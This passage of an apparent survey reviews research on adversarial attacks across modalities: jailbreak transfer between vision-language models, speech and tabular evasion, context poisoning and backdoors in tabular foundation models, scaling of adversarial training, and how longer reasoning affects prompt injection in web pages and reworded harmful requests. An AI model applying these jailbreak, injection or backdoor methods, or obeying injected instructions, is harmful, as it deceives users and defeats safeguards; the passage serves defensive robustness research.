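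Attacks transfer less well between Whisper, which was trained on transcribed web audio, and self-supervised recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested attacks designed only to make the transcript wrong. Attacks built on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to between 9% and 19%, but left Whisper's within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that most existing attacks also transfer poorly from Whisper to self-supervised recognisers. The cause is unclear because Whisper differs from them in its training, its architecture and the way it converts sound into numbers.

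### Images and text in vision-language models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found a similar lack of transfer for images. They tested over 40 open models with images designed to make a model comply with many harmful requests. Each image worked on the model used to build it but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. An image built on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

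The exceptions were pairs of nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and useful the answers were. When two models had the same starting weights but one had additional training data, an image built on one raised the other's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built on. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes. Images did not transfer between two otherwise identical models when only one had a preliminary training stage for the connector, which converts the image encoder's output for the language model.

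Text attacks had transferred more successfully between models. Earlier researchers had used open language models to build attacks that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that images might give an attacker too much freedom. A 512 by 512 pixel image has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible versions, vastly more than a 20-token text attack, so the search can easily find one that exploits a quirk of a single model. They did not claim that transferable image attacks were impossible.

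Later work did produce image attacks that transfer between models. For *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built an image on one open model and tested it on five others. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the average success rate rose from 6% without an attack to 52%. On two other sets, it rose from 41% to 71% and from 35% to 58.5%. The effect was smaller on three commercial models, where the success rate rose from 20% to 32%.

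The attack included the wording that accompanied the image, and on LLaVA-1.6 that wording alone succeeded on 91% of AdvBench requests. But on three other open models, success averaged 4% with the wording alone and 46% with the image added. Some of the earlier failures were therefore due to the attacks researchers had tried, not to models having no weaknesses in common.

### Changes to the data and changes inside the model

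Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers between models depends on what the attacker changes. A change to the input data can transfer because different models receive the same data. A change to a model's internal representation usually won't, because each model represents the data differently.

They made this exact with two networks. The first converts an input *x* into a representation φ(x), a list of *H* numbers, and multiplies it by a list of weights *w*:

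f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second uses the same representation rotated by a matrix *Q*, with its weights adjusted to match:

g(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The rotation cancels out, so the networks give the same output for every input. Any attack that changes the data *x* therefore has the same effect on both.

Now suppose that an attacker adds a change δ directly to the representation. The first network's output moves by w · δ, but the second's moves by (Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ). For a given size of change, the best attack on the first network points in the same direction as *w*. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is then

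R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated version *Qw*. With no rotation, *R* is 1 and the attack transfers fully. With a right angle, *R* is 0 and the attack does nothing.

If *Q* is a random rotation or reflection, *Qw* is equally likely to point in any direction. In a space with many dimensions, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to *w*. The average of *R* is exactly zero, since the attack is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

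√(2/(πH)).

For H = 4,096, a common size in language models, this is 1.2%. The chance that *R* is 0.1 or more in either direction is at most 2exp(−(H − 1) × 0.1²/2), or about 3 in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't compute identical functions and that they differ by more than a rotation. The derivation shows that representation attacks can fail to transfer even between models with identical behaviour, but not that attacks on the data will transfer between real models.

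### Tests in three kinds of model

The cleanest test used ten image classifiers with the same architecture and CIFAR-10 training photos, differing only in their random seed. Gupta and colleagues changed either the pixels or the numbers at a layer inside the network. Both kinds of attack worked on the classifier they were designed on. The pixel changes worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other classifiers, while the internal changes mostly failed. Changes at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks were still similar there. Since modality and training were the same throughout, the difference came from where the attack entered the network.

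For language models, the researchers replaced text tokens with 80 freely adjustable continuous vectors. These attacks rarely worked on separately developed models, whereas ordinary text attacks can. The attacks were erratic even on the source model, which weakens the comparison. But they transferred consistently between versions of one Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data. The average cosine similarity between these versions' representations (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle) was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for separately developed models.

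Gupta and colleagues then built text attacks on pairs of vision-language models and tried each on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. Sharing an image encoder made little difference, which is unsurprising because the tests included no images.

They argue that an image acts more like a change to the representation than like data, because each model's connector arranges the image's vectors differently. To test this, they bypassed the image encoder and connector and fitted changes to the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred, which suggests that the connector stops ordinary image attacks from transferring.

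Calling images representations is open to objection because an attacker who alters an image changes the same pixels for every model, which the strict definition counts as an attack on the data. The label fits only because the connectors differ so much, and nobody could know that without examining the models. The theory therefore explains failures to transfer better than it predicts them. Cui and colleagues' results also show that differences between connectors don't block every image attack. Gupta and colleagues studied only models with a separate image encoder and connector, so the explanation may not hold for models that process images and text together from the start.

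### Modality, training or point of entry

Modality alone can't account for the results, because attacks in each modality transfer in some cases and not in others.

| Modality | Attacks that transfer | Attacks that mostly don't |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Targeted attacks between self-supervised recognisers | Targeted attacks between supervised recognisers |
| Images | Pixel changes between image classifiers | Many pixel changes between vision-language models |
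| Text | Some changes to the words | Changes to the vectors that stand in for words |

The point of entry doesn't explain every result either. The attacks on DeepSpeech changed the input sound wave, and the copies had almost identical training, yet no attack with an unrelated target sentence transferred. In Gupta and colleagues' derivation, the two networks agree on every possible input, including altered ones, but real models may agree on ordinary inputs and differ on altered ones. Abdullah and colleagues' small recognisers agreed on 92% of ordinary inputs, but only 42% of targeted attacks transferred between them.

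Training has a large effect on whether attacks transfer, but a shared paradigm alone does not explain it. The non-robust features hypothesis predicts that attacks transfer better within a training paradigm. This held for self-supervised speech models, even when their exact objectives differed, but not for supervised ones, which resisted each other's targeted attacks. Transfer more plausibly depends on how similarly two models process the altered part of the input. Self-supervised training probably increases that similarity in speech models, and starting from the same weights increases it in language models. Similar processing of text and speech may also help typed jailbreaks work when spoken to the same omni-model.

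If this is right, the pretrained model a system was built from may predict whether an attack transfers to it better than its modality does. Olivier and Raj warned that when companies fine-tune private recognisers from public pretrained models, an attacker can use the public model to build attacks on the private one. Tabular foundation models could create the same risk if many organisations come to rely on the same one.

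## Attacks on tabular models as their training methods change

Tables offer something close to a natural experiment on training methods, because the data has kept its form while the methods for learning from it have changed twice. A bank still records incomes, debts and repayments in the same kind of table. For a long time, the standard method was decision trees, usually hundreds of them combined, as in random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost. Researchers then designed deep neural networks for tables and, more recently, tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL. A weakness that comes from the training method should appear or disappear as the methods change, while one that comes from tabular data should persist.

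Developers pretrain a tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, on many synthetic tables, which they generate with random models of cause and effect. A user then supplies labelled rows, called the context, together with the new row, and the model predicts the missing label in one pass, without further training. A bank would train XGBoost on last year's loans, but it would give TabPFN those loans as part of the input.

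The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training, because architecture and the amount of data changed too, and some attacks on neural networks don't work on tree-based models.

### What an attacker can change in a table

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses data from the American company Lending Club to identify which parts of a loan application an attacker can change. An applicant can't change 19 of the 47 inputs because the company controls them, and about ten rules connect the columns.

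Take an invented applicant who asks for $12,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The monthly payment on a loan of *L* at monthly rate *r* over *n* months is

L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)),

which is $399 here. She earns $2,500 a month and already pays $500 a month on other debts, so debt would take up 35.9% of her income. Suppose the model predicts default whenever that share is above 33%.

| Change | Debt as a share of income | Consistent row? | Cost to the applicant |
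|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | Yes | None |
| Payment column lowered to $320 | 32.8% | No | None |
| Stated income raised to $2,750 | 32.7% | Yes | Risk of getting caught lying |
| Term extended to 60 months | 30.7% | Yes | $1,667 more interest |

A payment of $320 doesn't match the loan's amount, rate and term, so a simple check would catch it. The last two changes pass that check. Adding two years to a loan isn't a tiny change, but nobody would find the application odd. The cost of making a change limits this attacker more than the risk of someone noticing it.

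The longer loan term may also change the correct label, which rarely happens with photos. Lower payments may make the applicant more likely to repay, in which case the model is right to approve her. The new row is an adversarial example only if she would still default, and nobody can tell that by looking at the row. The tests below assume that the original label still holds.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) judges how imperceptible an attack is by how far a row moves, how many columns change, how unusual the new row is, and how much of the change falls on columns that normally vary little. It tests five attacks from image research against four models on eleven datasets. On Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, the three attacks that cap the change to each column turned every row into a statistical outlier. An attack that minimises the total change did so for only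 6% to 9% of rows, but it fooled the models less often.

Attacks that ignore the rules of a table can make a model look either weaker or stronger than it is. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions from four columns. Two attacks designed for images got every malicious row they tried classified as harmless. However, one of these methods put values as high as 247,739 in places where only 0 and 1 are possible. Silva and colleagues therefore gave less weight to rows that had moved too far. For the most distant rows, the weight is

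T / (20(x − T/2)),

where *T* is the largest distance that counts in full and *x* is the distance beyond it. With T = 4.02 and x at about 142, the weight is 0.14%, so a 100% success rate shrinks to 0.14%.

A2PM, an attack built for tables, succeeded on 84.5% of the malicious rows with no discount. In the worst case, the model's robustness score was 13 out of 100 against attacks that followed the rules and 73 against attacks that broke them. Someone who tested only with attacks that broke the rules would have rated the model as robust. This was one model on one dataset, and *T* is a statistical cut-off that doesn't measure how much effort an attack would take.

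### Deep networks and adversarial training

Simonetto and colleagues used an attack that respects the rules, called the Constrained Adaptive Attack. Its first stage repeatedly changes a row in the direction that most increases

L(x) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ),

where L(x) is the model's error on row *x* and each ωᵢ is a rule. The penalty grows as the row breaks a rule more badly, and a repair step makes the columns consistent again. The second stage is a genetic algorithm, which generates many altered rows and keeps those that do best on three aims: a wrong prediction, a small change and few broken rules.

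The TabularBench benchmark covers loans, phishing links, botnet traffic, malware and survival in intensive care. It includes over 200 models across five architectures, with and without adversarial training and extra synthetic data. The researchers attacked only one class in each dataset, such as the loans that borrowers failed to repay. Robust accuracy is the share of that class that a model still classifies correctly under attack. An altered row that breaks the rules counts as a failed attack.

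These are the results for loans without synthetic data. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training, then for adversarial training.

| Architecture | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |

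STG's accuracy under attack fell sharply after adversarial training, which seems to be mostly because its accuracy without an attack fell too. The retrained model predicted repayment for most loans, so it missed most defaults with or without an attack. Dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy without one shows that STG withstood the attack on 81% of the rows it got right before adversarial training, and 78% afterwards.

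On phishing links, adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 11.0% to 91.8%. But the model now labelled most links as phishing, including about 59% of the legitimate ones, and its overall accuracy fell from 94.6% to 70.0%. A model can get high robust accuracy on a single class by always predicting that class, so this measure needs to be read alongside overall accuracy.

With ordinary training, robust accuracy depended even more on the dataset than on the architecture. Averaged over architectures, it ranged from 13% for loans to 95% for malware, while the averages over datasets ranged from 23% for TabNet to 70% for STG. All five architectures reached at least 93% on malware, and three of the five did on botnet traffic. Part of the gap between datasets exists because loans are hard to predict even without an attack. Still, calling tabular models fragile in general hides most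 of the variation.

If the number of inputs determined how easy a table is to attack, the malware table, with 24,222 columns, should have been the easiest target. Most of those columns appear in every rule, which may leave an attacker little freedom. The search may also have missed some attacks because it had to cover so many columns.

VIME, the only one of the five architectures that depends on self-supervised training, ranked fourth with an average of 48%. One network isn't enough to isolate the effect of self-supervision, but this result shows no sign of a large advantage.

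### Trees and foundation models under the same attack

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the Constrained Adaptive Attack on two foundation models, two tree methods and the five deep networks, using three of the TabularBench datasets. Each cell below gives accuracy on the attacked class, first without an attack and then under attack.

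| Model | Type | Loans | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Trees | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | Trees | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | Deep network | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabTransformer | Deep network | 70.2% → 5.6% | 93.6% → 8.3% | 75.5% → 46.0% |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
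| TabICL | Foundation model | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

Under attack, both foundation models scored within 9 points of XGBoost on every dataset. The weakness remained after two changes in training method. On all three datasets, the most and least robust models were both deep networks, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice between trees, deep networks and foundation models.

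The comparison may overstate how robust the tree models are. They have no gradient, which the first stage of the attack needs, so only the genetic algorithm could be used on them. The foundation models were limited to a context of at most 10,000 rows, while the other models could learn from the full training sets. None of the figures is a guaranteed minimum. When Djilani and colleagues raised the genetic algorithm's budget from 50 rounds to 200, the foundation models' robust accuracy on phishing links fell by more than half.

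Attacks built against one method also worked on others. On loan data, rows altered to fool TabPFN cut XGBoost's accuracy from 67.9% to 32.7%. Rows altered to fool VIME cut TabPFN's accuracy to 9.9%, about as low as a direct attack did. An attacker could therefore use a foundation model such as TabPFN as a stand-in for a bank's private model, with only a modest number of labelled rows and no training.

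The speech results suggested that attacks transfer better between models with the same kind of training, but they didn't in these tabular tests. On phishing links, adversarial rows built using TabPFN lowered XGBoost's accuracy by 44 points and that of TabICL, the other foundation model, by only 30. The losses were 23 and 15 points respectively on intensive-care data, and almost equal on loans.

One reason may be that these attacks had an easier goal than the speech attacks, which had to produce a chosen sentence. With only two classes, any mistake gives the attacker the desired label. The changes may also have made some loans genuinely resemble ones that borrowers repay, in which case any accurate model would change its prediction, however it was trained.

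### Adversarial training in the context

Because a foundation model takes its labelled examples as input, a developer can make it more robust without changing its weights. Djilani and colleagues split the context into five parts. They attacked the rows in one part while the model used the other four as context, then put the altered rows back into the context with their correct labels. They repeated this for each part, over as many as 20 rounds, always starting from the original rows so that the changes didn't accumulate.

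The method raised TabPFN's robust accuracy from 9.0% to 41.2% on loans, from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing links, and from 30.8% to 51.5% on intensive care data. TabICL improved by similar or larger amounts. Accuracy on unaltered data fell slightly in most cases. Adversarial training of TabPFN's weights helped much less, raising robust accuracy on loans to only 12.0%. However, Djilani and colleagues used a very small learning rate and few rounds, so longer training might have worked better.

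Adversarially trained TabTransformer still did better on loans, at 69.9%. The defence also depended on the attack used to build it. When Djilani and colleagues built TabPFN's new context with only the first stage of the attack, robust accuracy against the full attack reached only 14.7% on loans and barely changed on phishing links. As with older networks, learning from altered examples made TabPFN more robust, but those examples needed to come from a strong attack.

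### Corrupting the labelled rows

The attacks described so far changed the row that a model had to classify. An attacker who can write to a company's database could change the labelled rows instead. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under one clean condition and eight with altered data. Some conditions changed the rows to be classified as well as the labelled ones. XGBoost trained on the same altered rows that TabPFN received as context.

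| Condition | TabPFN accuracy | XGBoost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| Extra noisy rows | 84.5% | 82.1% |
| Wrong labels on the most central rows | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| A mislabelled row at the centre of a class | 85.5% | 82.7% |
| Wrong labels near the class boundary | 84.3% | 81.9% |
| Cube-root rescaling | 84.8% | 82.8% |
| Soft-exponential rescaling | 81.0% | 79.6% |
| Ranks in place of values | 75.6% | 73.7% |
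| Main patterns of variation shrunk, minor ones enlarged | 79.6% | 75.8% |

TabPFN was ahead in every condition, but mostly by about as much as on clean data, and its lead with ranks was within the margin of error. The changes that hurt most were largely the same for both models. The clearest difference came from wrong labels on central rows, where XGBoost lost 4.6 points and TabPFN lost 2.6. All the losses are small compared with those in Djilani and colleagues' tests, because these changes were fixed in advance rather than tailored to each row's weak point.

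The foundation models also differed from one another. On a smaller set of 24 datasets, replacing values with ranks lowered TabPFN's performance by 8.0 points and TabICL's by 10.1, but lowered that of Mitra, a third foundation model, by only 0.4. Biloš and colleagues attribute this to Mitra's preprocessing, which already converts values to quantiles. As with the pixel constants in CLIP, preprocessing explains a difference that someone could easily attribute to training.

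Corruption aimed at a single prediction is far more effective. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) replaced one row of the context with a copy of the row to be classified, but with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, that one row reversed 65% of TabPFN-3.5's correct predictions and 53% of TabICLv2's, although the context held up to 2,400 rows. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the right label reversed almost none, so the wrong label caused the reversals. Performance on other rows hardly changed, so the attack would be hard to notice from overall accuracy.

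Some older methods had the same weakness. When Alparslan trained other models on the corrupted rows, the random forest's predictions almost always reversed, and CatBoost's reversed about as often as the foundation models' did. Predictions hardly ever reversed in logistic regression, which fits one weight per column and so can't fit a single row separately from the rest. Susceptibility here seems to depend on how closely a model fits individual examples, and some tree-based models and foundation models fit them closely.

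Attackers can also use the context to plant backdoors, which make a model misclassify any row containing a chosen pattern. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted a pattern in 10 of 2,000 context rows describing network traffic and labelled those rows harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 96% of malicious rows with the pattern as harmless, and TabICL more than 99%. The pattern used extreme values that a basic check might catch. Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on clean rows in this test, so it doesn't show whether trees resist backdoors. They cite earlier work in which researchers planted strong backdoors in XGBoost through its training data.

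Tabular foundation models therefore remain vulnerable to altered inputs, mislabelled examples and backdoors, as tree models were. They also add a new risk, because a foundation model that reads from a live database can use a false row in its next prediction, whereas corrupted data can harm XGBoost only after someone retrains it. The attacker can then delete the row. Alparslan therefore recommends controlling who can write to the context, recording which rows each prediction used, and checking the context at prediction time. A search for duplicates would easily find the exact copies in his experiment, but a less obvious false row might be harder to find.

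## Whether larger models fail less in every modality

Newer models are often both larger than older ones and trained differently, so an apparent effect of training can be an effect of size. "Larger" can also mean more parameters, more training data, more computing power for adversarial training, or more time to reason before answering, and each of these affects robustness differently.

### Parameters and data in 36 vision models

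*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 published image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests used colour shifts, two kinds of geometric overlay, objects pasted onto artificial backgrounds, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. An attack succeeded if a model got an altered photo wrong after getting the original right. (The artistic renditions have no originals, so the researchers estimated success from the drop in accuracy.)

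Attack success fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the larger models had usually learned from more images, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. The researchers therefore fitted both together:

attack success (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

With the number of parameters fixed, ten times as many images lowers attack success by half a point. The other 2.7 points came from model size, because a tenfold increase in images in this collection went with about 1.64 times as many parameters (12.53 × log₁₀(1.64) ≈ 2.7).

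Data can still matter, because the number of images is a poor measure of their quality. Among four CLIP models of the same size, attack success ranged from 18.5% to 27.1% depending on the dataset, and the largest dataset didn't produce the lowest rate. The largest version of DINOv2, a self-supervised model trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest rate overall, at 10.3%. Two SigLIP models, which use contrastive training, came close to that rate with about 155 times as much data.

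The averages for the three training paradigms differ by at most 6.4 points. In the table below, the typical size is a geometric mean, and the last column shows the two-variable fit applied to the models' published sizes.

| Training | Models | Typical parameters | Attack success | Expected from size and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9 | 113 million | 34.3% | 33.7% |
| Self-supervised | 11 | 172 million | 28.4% | 31.0% |
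| Contrastive | 16 | 342 million | 27.9% | 26.4% |

Once size and data are taken into account, the contrastive models no longer have an advantage over the supervised models, and the self-supervised models keep about half of theirs. Four of the eleven self-supervised models are DINOv2 models, so the choice of training images may explain the remaining advantage.

According to the paper's abstract, training objectives, data quality and architecture are more decisive than raw scale. But the paper describes the effect of the training paradigm as minimal in its list of contributions and limited in its conclusion. The results support the weaker claim, because the spreads of the three groups overlap widely and most of the gap between their averages follows model size. The controlled tests of CLIP's training also found that the objective had little effect on robustness to natural shifts. The training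 paradigm could still have a small effect, since these 36 models weren't trained to be compared with each other.

Adversarial training gave a different result. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos, half of them covered with a geometric pattern, and tested it on ten easy classes under a heavier pattern. It classified 87.2% of the images correctly, compared with 26.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. This matched the accuracy of a DINOv2 model with over three times as many parameters and over a hundred times as many training images. The training also protected against patterns with new shapes, but not new colours.

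None of the attacks in the survey used a model's gradients, and many of the changes were easy to see. The survey's results are therefore more relevant to distribution shift than to tiny perturbations calculated to fool a model.

### Adversarial training in image models

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far more adversarial training can help against calculated perturbations. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic photos in the style of CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. If the synthetic photos were of perfect quality, the error would follow

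L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and the dataset grow. *E* is the error that remains however large they become.

Bartoldson and colleagues used these fits to choose the sizes and trained a network that classified 73.7% of attacked photos correctly, about 3 points above the previous best. Adding parameters was not always the best use of computing power. A network with 79 million parameters beat an earlier leading network with 267 million on the same training budget because it could learn from more images.

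The fits also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, whereas the best network took a little over 10²¹. Such a long extrapolation is fragile, but a small test with people gave a similar ceiling. Three of the researchers tried to classify the 2,629 attacked photos that had fooled the network. Their average accuracy would be 90.5% if they got all the other photos right.

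They failed on many photos because the attack had changed what the photos showed. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the photos invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable or the photo now seemed to show an object of another class. Without those photos, the network would score 79.5% and people 96.5%. Part of the ceiling therefore comes from how researchers define the attack, and scaling could not remove that part.

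### Adversarial training in language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied text mainly through classifiers, whose wrong answers are easy to recognise. They fine-tuned Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam. Their main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text.

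Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

In one test of harmful requests, larger versions of the chatbot Qwen2.5 did consistently resist attack better. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had already received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

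Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power in total because each round used more.

Whether that makes larger models harder to protect depends on whether the compute needed for defence is measured in absolute terms or as a share of pretraining compute. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the spam results for models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Pretraining a model ten times as large takes ten times as much compute, so the compute needed for defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the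 smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The estimate is uncertain (the 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78), and it comes from one task with two runs per size.

Attackers can also spend more. For each model size, Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. The relationship is roughly

attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^s, with s < 1.

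In a hypothetical case where s = 0.5, if the defender spends four times as much, the attacker has to spend only twice as much to keep up, so the attacker gains when both budgets grow equally. The attacker had this advantage at every model size studied, but it shrank as models grew, and larger models cost more to attack to begin with. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model will cost more than defending it.

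This projection may understate defenders' prospects, because they train a model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to search again for every text. It may also overstate them, because attackers can change methods. Large models trained against text added at the end kept most of their protection when the added text came slightly earlier, but no model was reliably protected when it came at the start.

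In both images and text, scaling up adversarial training improves robustness, but neither study found that size alone would be enough. Further training brought text classifiers of every size below 5% attack success, while the best image network still misclassified 26% of attacked photos. This difference doesn't show that text is easier to defend, because the tasks and attacks also differed. A spam filter chooses between two answers, and the CIFAR-10 network chooses among ten. The text attack added a few tokens that left the correct label unchanged, while the image attack could alter every pixel and sometimes erased the object.

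### Size without further training

Smaller comparisons of language models also find no reliable benefit from size alone. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven small open models. Jailbreaks tended to succeed less often against the larger ones (rank correlation −0.64), but the sample is too small to rule out chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, and 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion.

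*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that attacking the larger ones took more computing power without an equal gain in robustness. That can happen because each query to a larger model uses more computing power. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of reward models, which rate other models' answers, and found that the middle size was generally the most robust. One attack, which inserts sentences into the text, worked better the larger the model was.

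The effect of size can also depend on the type of failure. In a pilot study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale measured how much computing power it took to correct several faults by fine-tuning. The amount needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size. The amount needed to correct sycophancy rose almost in proportion to size, though this estimate was too uncertain to classify. The study covered only one modality and one family of models.

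In vision-language models, the effect of size on robustness depends on which part is enlarged. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) kept the image encoder the same and enlarged the language model from 7 to 13 billion parameters. Under the strongest image attack, the larger model did better on three of six tests and worse on the other three. They suggest that the attack corrupts the encoder's output, which a better language model can't repair. Enlarging the language model may therefore do little against image attacks.

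### More reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and developers can let it write more of them without retraining it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this made OpenAI's o1 models harder to attack. In one task, they asked the model to work out a sum and ignore a marked passage, which an attacker had filled with examples pushing it to answer "42". The attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests in which the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

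The clearest exception was requests for harmful information. An attacking model could usually reword the request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and more reasoning by the target model didn't help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity in the rules than to the target model's ability to apply them.

In some tests, attack success also rose before it fell as the model reasoned more. One attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, and the model first needed enough reasoning to work out the pattern. Another attack, which urged the model to reason less, worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. When 40 people tried to break o1-preview by hand, they needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, but the averages at the three levels in between were almost the same.

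More reasoning helped much less with images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on photos with pixel changes designed to fool other models. More reasoning cut its error rate only from 46% to 39%.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) traces this apparent difference between modalities to training. The paper proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the training data. To follow an instruction such as "describe the object, not the text on it", a model must first represent the altered image well enough to apply the instruction to it.

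This was tested on three versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different amounts of adversarial training, using the 200 attacked photos from the o1 test. Each version answered a multiple-choice question, either directly or after reasoning.

| Version | Adversarial training | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
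| Delta2 | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues counted only the gains of the two adversarially trained versions as statistically significant. But FARE's gain was only 3 points, or six photos, larger than that of the version without adversarial training, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. Two much larger models, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 and 0.5 points on a harder version of the question, so size didn't substitute for adversarial training here.

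An experiment with direct access to the models gave a clearer result. The researchers repeated a correct description of the picture in the prompt, rather than adding reasoning, and counted how many steps an attacker needed to force a wrong answer. With large pixel changes, five repetitions raised the average from 25 to 63 steps for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained version. FARE gained little against large changes (6.7 to 9.2 steps) and more against small ones (18.8 to 27.2), as expected if small changes keep an image closer to the model's training data.

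Letting InternVL 3.5, a true reasoning model, reason for thousands of tokens brought significant gains only after its image encoder had been adversarially trained.

If the hypothesis is right, reasoning should protect a model in any modality where it has already learned to handle inputs similar to the attacked ones. The hypothesis's weakness is that McDonald and colleagues didn't directly measure how closely the attacked inputs resembled the training data. They inferred it from the amount of adversarial training and the size of the pixel changes, which also affect how hard an attack is.

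In newer results on text, models mostly fail less when they reason more. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests that models had to piece together from a long text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), multi-turn attacks on Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, succeeded 97% of the time in its standard mode and 42% in its thinking mode. The same study found no systematic link between robustness and the number of parameters.

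Longer reasoning becomes a risk when an attacker can see it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that robustness fell steadily with longer reasoning if the intermediate steps counted as output, because each step is another chance to reveal something harmful. If each step independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

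### Frontier models in 2026

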